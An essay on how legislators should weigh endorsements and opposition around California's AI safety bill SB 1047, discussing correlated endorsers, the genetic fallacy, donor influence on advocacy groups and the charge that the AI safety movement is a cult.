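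The formula wrongly treats all endorsers as equally well informed. In an essay that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Ball wrote that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA to support SB 1047, and that some of them dismissed the possibility of an AI catastrophe. These performers were independent in that they did not get their opinions from AI safety researchers. But a legislator could learn more from their support about the bill's popularity than about whether its safety tests would work.

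Some philosophers also think this kind of discount can go too far. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Alvin Goldman's case against simply counting experts relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that is not true in general. One reason for caution about the discount is that following somebody else can take judgment. If a union supports a bill because it trusts Encode, its support is still some evidence in the bill's favour, provided the union chooses its allies carefully and could have refused.

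### The opponents' endorsements

Letters from trade associations should likewise count for less when the associations share members. Suppose a large AI company pays dues to three associations, and each sends the legislature a letter against a bill. The company may have influenced all three letters. If many other companies also belong to all three associations, the letters together may deserve little more weight than one letter.

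SB 1047 had 39 registered supporters and 21 registered opponents in June 2024, but that lead shrinks if the positions within each list are correlated. At a correlation of r = 0.1, the supporters are equivalent to 8.1 independent endorsements and the opponents to 7.0. At r = 0.5, each list counts as about two. The correlation could well differ between the two sides. But a critic who discounts the AI safety groups because they share donors, while counting every business association in full, is applying a double standard.

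Ball did something close to this when he contrasted the bill's small circle of supporters with the hundreds of academics, venture capitalists, start-up founders, large technology companies and prominent Democrats in Congress who opposed it. Many of these opponents were connected too. Venture capitalists own shares in start-ups, and founders need their money. An account that Astral Codex Ten quotes also traces part of the Democrats' opposition to Fei-Fei Li's article in Fortune. The letter from members of Congress cited the article prominently, as did Nancy Pelosi's statement, which called Li California's top AI academic. The politicians may have had other reasons, but they seem to have relied partly on Li for technical questions.

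Barnett's approach also suggests giving extra weight to positions that are hard to predict. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety predicted that venture capitalists would oppose SB 1047 whatever it contained. If he was right, legislators could learn nothing about the bill's contents from their opposition. The same would be true of support from a group that would back any bill with "AI safety" in the title. Elon Musk's support and Zoe Lofgren's opposition were harder to predict, so they were more informative.

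### When the source of an argument matters

All of this concerns how much a legislator should trust somebody's word. But when a claim's content is open to inspection, judging it by its origin is what logic textbooks call the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains that an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, regardless of who makes it or why. He gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that she would otherwise lose her seat. Her position may still be right, even though her motive is not admirable.

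During the fight over SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz objected to the bill's rule on adapting existing models. The firm had money at stake, but anyone could check its objection by reading the bill. Legislators later corrected the flaw, which they would have left in place if they had dismissed the objection because of its source. They could test the sponsors' arguments for audits or whistleblower protection in the same way, without looking into anyone's funding.

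People can also make this mistake in a bill's favour. Klement imagines a case where the politician's position cost her campaign contributions instead. People might applaud her courage, but that wouldn't make her right about guns. Scott Wiener lost supporters over SB 1047, and Hendrycks gave up his shares in Gray Swan. These facts are evidence that the two men were sincere, but not that the bill was good.

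Klement thinks that a belief's origins do matter when someone argues that it is probably true because so many people hold it. A critic can fairly reply that pressure to conform explains their agreement better. This reply defeats the argument from numbers, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. To do that, a critic would have to show that the believers' way of forming opinions produces more errors than truths, which is rare, since even random answers to yes-or-no questions are right about half the time.

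So when a sponsor says that a long list of groups supports the bill, opponents can fairly reply that the same donors fund many of them. That reply is a fallacy if the sponsor has just explained how a model could help someone make a weapon and why a test would detect that ability.

Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, would let critics question a belief's origins more often. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), he argues that a belief's history is irrelevant only if very strong independent evidence supports the belief. Tobacco companies once pointed out that Nazi Germany had pioneered public smoking bans. This was a bad argument because overwhelming evidence shows that smoking is harmful, regardless of who discovered it. Where such evidence is missing, Boudry thinks it is reasonable to ask how people came to believe what they do.

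Researchers can test some of the claims behind the AI bills, such as whether a model gives useful instructions for a cyberattack, but nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. Campos and Schiff contrast this with environmental policy, where campaigners can measure water quality or carbon emissions and learn from failure. The origin of a belief therefore matters more for a forecast of extinction than for the narrower dangers the bills describe. It matters equally for confident forecasts that nothing will go wrong, many of which come from people with investments in AI.

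The movement's own writers accept part of this. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, notes that the chemist Kekulé first saw the structure of benzene in a dream, which is no reason to reject it. But it also advises people to clear their minds when they learn that many of their ideas may have come from a flawed source, because people change their minds less often than they think. By that standard, someone who learned about AI risk from a few closely connected writers has reason to re-examine the arguments.

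### Did the grants change anyone's mind?

A group may share a donor's opinion because the donor's money changed the group's mind, or because the donor chose a group that already agreed. The list of grants looks the same either way. If the money changed the group's mind, its endorsement is partly the donor's opinion, but a group that already agreed may have reached its view independently, and the grant only helped publicize it.

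Paying for some people to be heard can still mislead a legislature about how common their view is. If ten of a hundred researchers are worried about AI, and a donor pays those ten to visit legislators while the other ninety stay at work, a legislator who meets all ten might conclude that most researchers are worried. This can happen even though each visitor is sincere and may have excellent reasons.

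In the field as a whole, the belief came before most of the money. According to Campos and Schiff, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI. It turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligent system might do enormous harm. Open Philanthropy started its AI risk programme more than a decade later. Its grants can't have created a belief that people already held, but they may have helped spread it.

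To tell whether donors influenced the bills' sponsors, one would have to compare what each group said before and after its first grant. A sudden change of subject after the money arrived would suggest that the donor had influenced the group. If the group's campaigns stayed the same, the donor probably chose it because it already agreed. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 provides another test, because it ended Sam Bankman-Fried's giving. If his grantees had held their views for the money, some of them should have lost interest in AI safety.

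Encode would be the most useful case. According to Astral Codex Ten, it had been growing for four years by the time of the veto, so it started in about 2020 and has a record from well before SB 1047. But Encode hasn't published the dates of its grants, and outsiders can't make the full comparison without them.

The Center for AI Safety depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, so it may have no substantial record from before the grants. What Hendrycks and his co-founder, Oliver Zhang, wrote before they set it up would be better evidence. Economic Security California Action had not adopted these donors' language about catastrophe when Wiener introduced SB 1047, whatever support it may have received from them.

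ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the same month that FTX collapsed. Over the following year, many people became interested in AI policy, and funders gave more money for it. A group that took up the subject in 2023 might have been responding to the funding or to the news, and the date alone doesn't show which.

### What the word "cult" added

Marc Andreessen used the word "cult" in June 2023, and it soon became a common insult in arguments about AI policy. Calling a witness a cultist goes further than saying that donors pay her salary. It implies that she would believe in the danger whatever the evidence, because everyone around her does and nobody she trusts disputes it. In the formula, r is then close to 1, and a hundred such witnesses count as one at most. A legislator who accepted the charge could ignore their testimony without answering it.

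Ball, a critic, wrote that the AI safety movement's nonprofits and publications had created "a kind of doomer echo chamber", in which people relied on ideas such as an AI that pretends to be friendly. As evidence, he cited an OpenAI employee who had called the community "structurally power-seeking". But the employee had published this criticism on LessWrong, one of the community's main forums, which weakens the claim that the community's members hear no dissent.

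The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in a November 2023 post that effective altruism had become "cultish". Nirit Weiss-Blatt quoted him in an article on the movement's funding, which Techdirt filed under a joke heading that called the donors a cult. Pinker, who said he had been a fan of the movement, was objecting in the post to how it spent its money, and he gave no example of anyone suppressing doubt.

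Campos and Schiff report a more academic version of the charge, that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", which they attribute to an article in Science. They think this criticism comes partly from the rationalist community's distinctive habits of argument. In the article, *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and Nelson argued that the field's mainly technical agenda could not deal with critical questions about AI. A field can be too narrow in this way without punishing anyone who disagrees.

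Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, provides more detailed evidence. Its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who work together, live together and date one another, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and many of whom depend on the same few donors. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. One answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The article warns that people in such a circle may mistake groupthink for truth.

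This is good evidence that the field was insular, and a reason to give less weight to endorsements from inside it. It is weaker evidence that the field was a cult. Neither Ball nor Transformer describes anyone who lost a grant, a job or friends for doubting that AI was dangerous. The researchers who complained to Politico in 2023 did so anonymously, perhaps because they feared such consequences, but Krueger published his criticism on LessWrong under his own name. Transformer also reports that Hendrycks called a fashionable area of safety research "misguided" and blamed its popularity on Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

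### Disagreement inside the movement and agreement outside it

People in the movement also disagreed about questions that mattered for the bills. According to Campos and Schiff, some thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were more careful than their competitors, while others thought the two companies were mainly to blame for speeding up a dangerous technology. Some wanted to stop advanced development until researchers knew how to make it safe, and others hoped to use better models to automate safety research. Some members also questioned their own work. Lightcone Infrastructure closed a core programme because it was seriously worried that the programme might have done more harm than good.

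They also disagreed about SB 1047. Many AI safety advocates wanted a stricter bill, while Anthropic, which had close ties to the movement, asked Wiener to weaken it. After the veto, supporters argued about whether to ally with unions and with campaigners against misinformation. Robert Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, raised the idea of a broad alliance publicly, so Ball was able to read it and argue against it.

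These arguments don't fully answer the charge, because people can quarrel about tactics without questioning a shared premise. Nearly everyone in the movement's AI wing thinks the risk deserves serious attention, but that is why they joined, just as people who work for an anti-smoking charity think smoking is harmful. Their disagreement about how large the danger is provides better evidence. Campos and Schiff write that from about 2015 influence passed from the field's pessimistic founders to people who expected slower progress and thought the technical problems were easier to solve. The movement's central belief changed considerably, which would be surprising if only conformity held it together.

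Group pressure also doesn't easily explain support from outside the circle. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both backed SB 1047, had made their reputations in AI long before effective altruists took an interest in it. Bengio signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause, and Hinton left Google that spring because of his growing concern about the risks. Ball mentioned both men but counted them among a "handful of academics" who lent the movement credibility.

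Ball was right that two famous names don't amount to a consensus. Hinton and Bengio had been close colleagues for decades, so their opinions were not fully independent. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, opposed the bill, as did his employer, Meta. A legislator would learn little from counting the three, but their disagreement shows that an expert could take either side without belonging to a cult.

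Matthew Adelstein correctly replied to Sacks that a risk is no less serious because rich people believe in it, and that to argue otherwise is a genetic fallacy. But Adelstein was himself appealing to endorsements when he told Roytburg that "even AI developers" took the risk of extinction seriously, and those endorsements should be discounted too. Campos and Schiff report that DeepMind's founders had close links with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from the start, and that one of the institute's founders introduced them to their first investor. The developers' opinion is still useful because they know the technology well, but some of them learned to worry about it from the same people as the bills' sponsors did.
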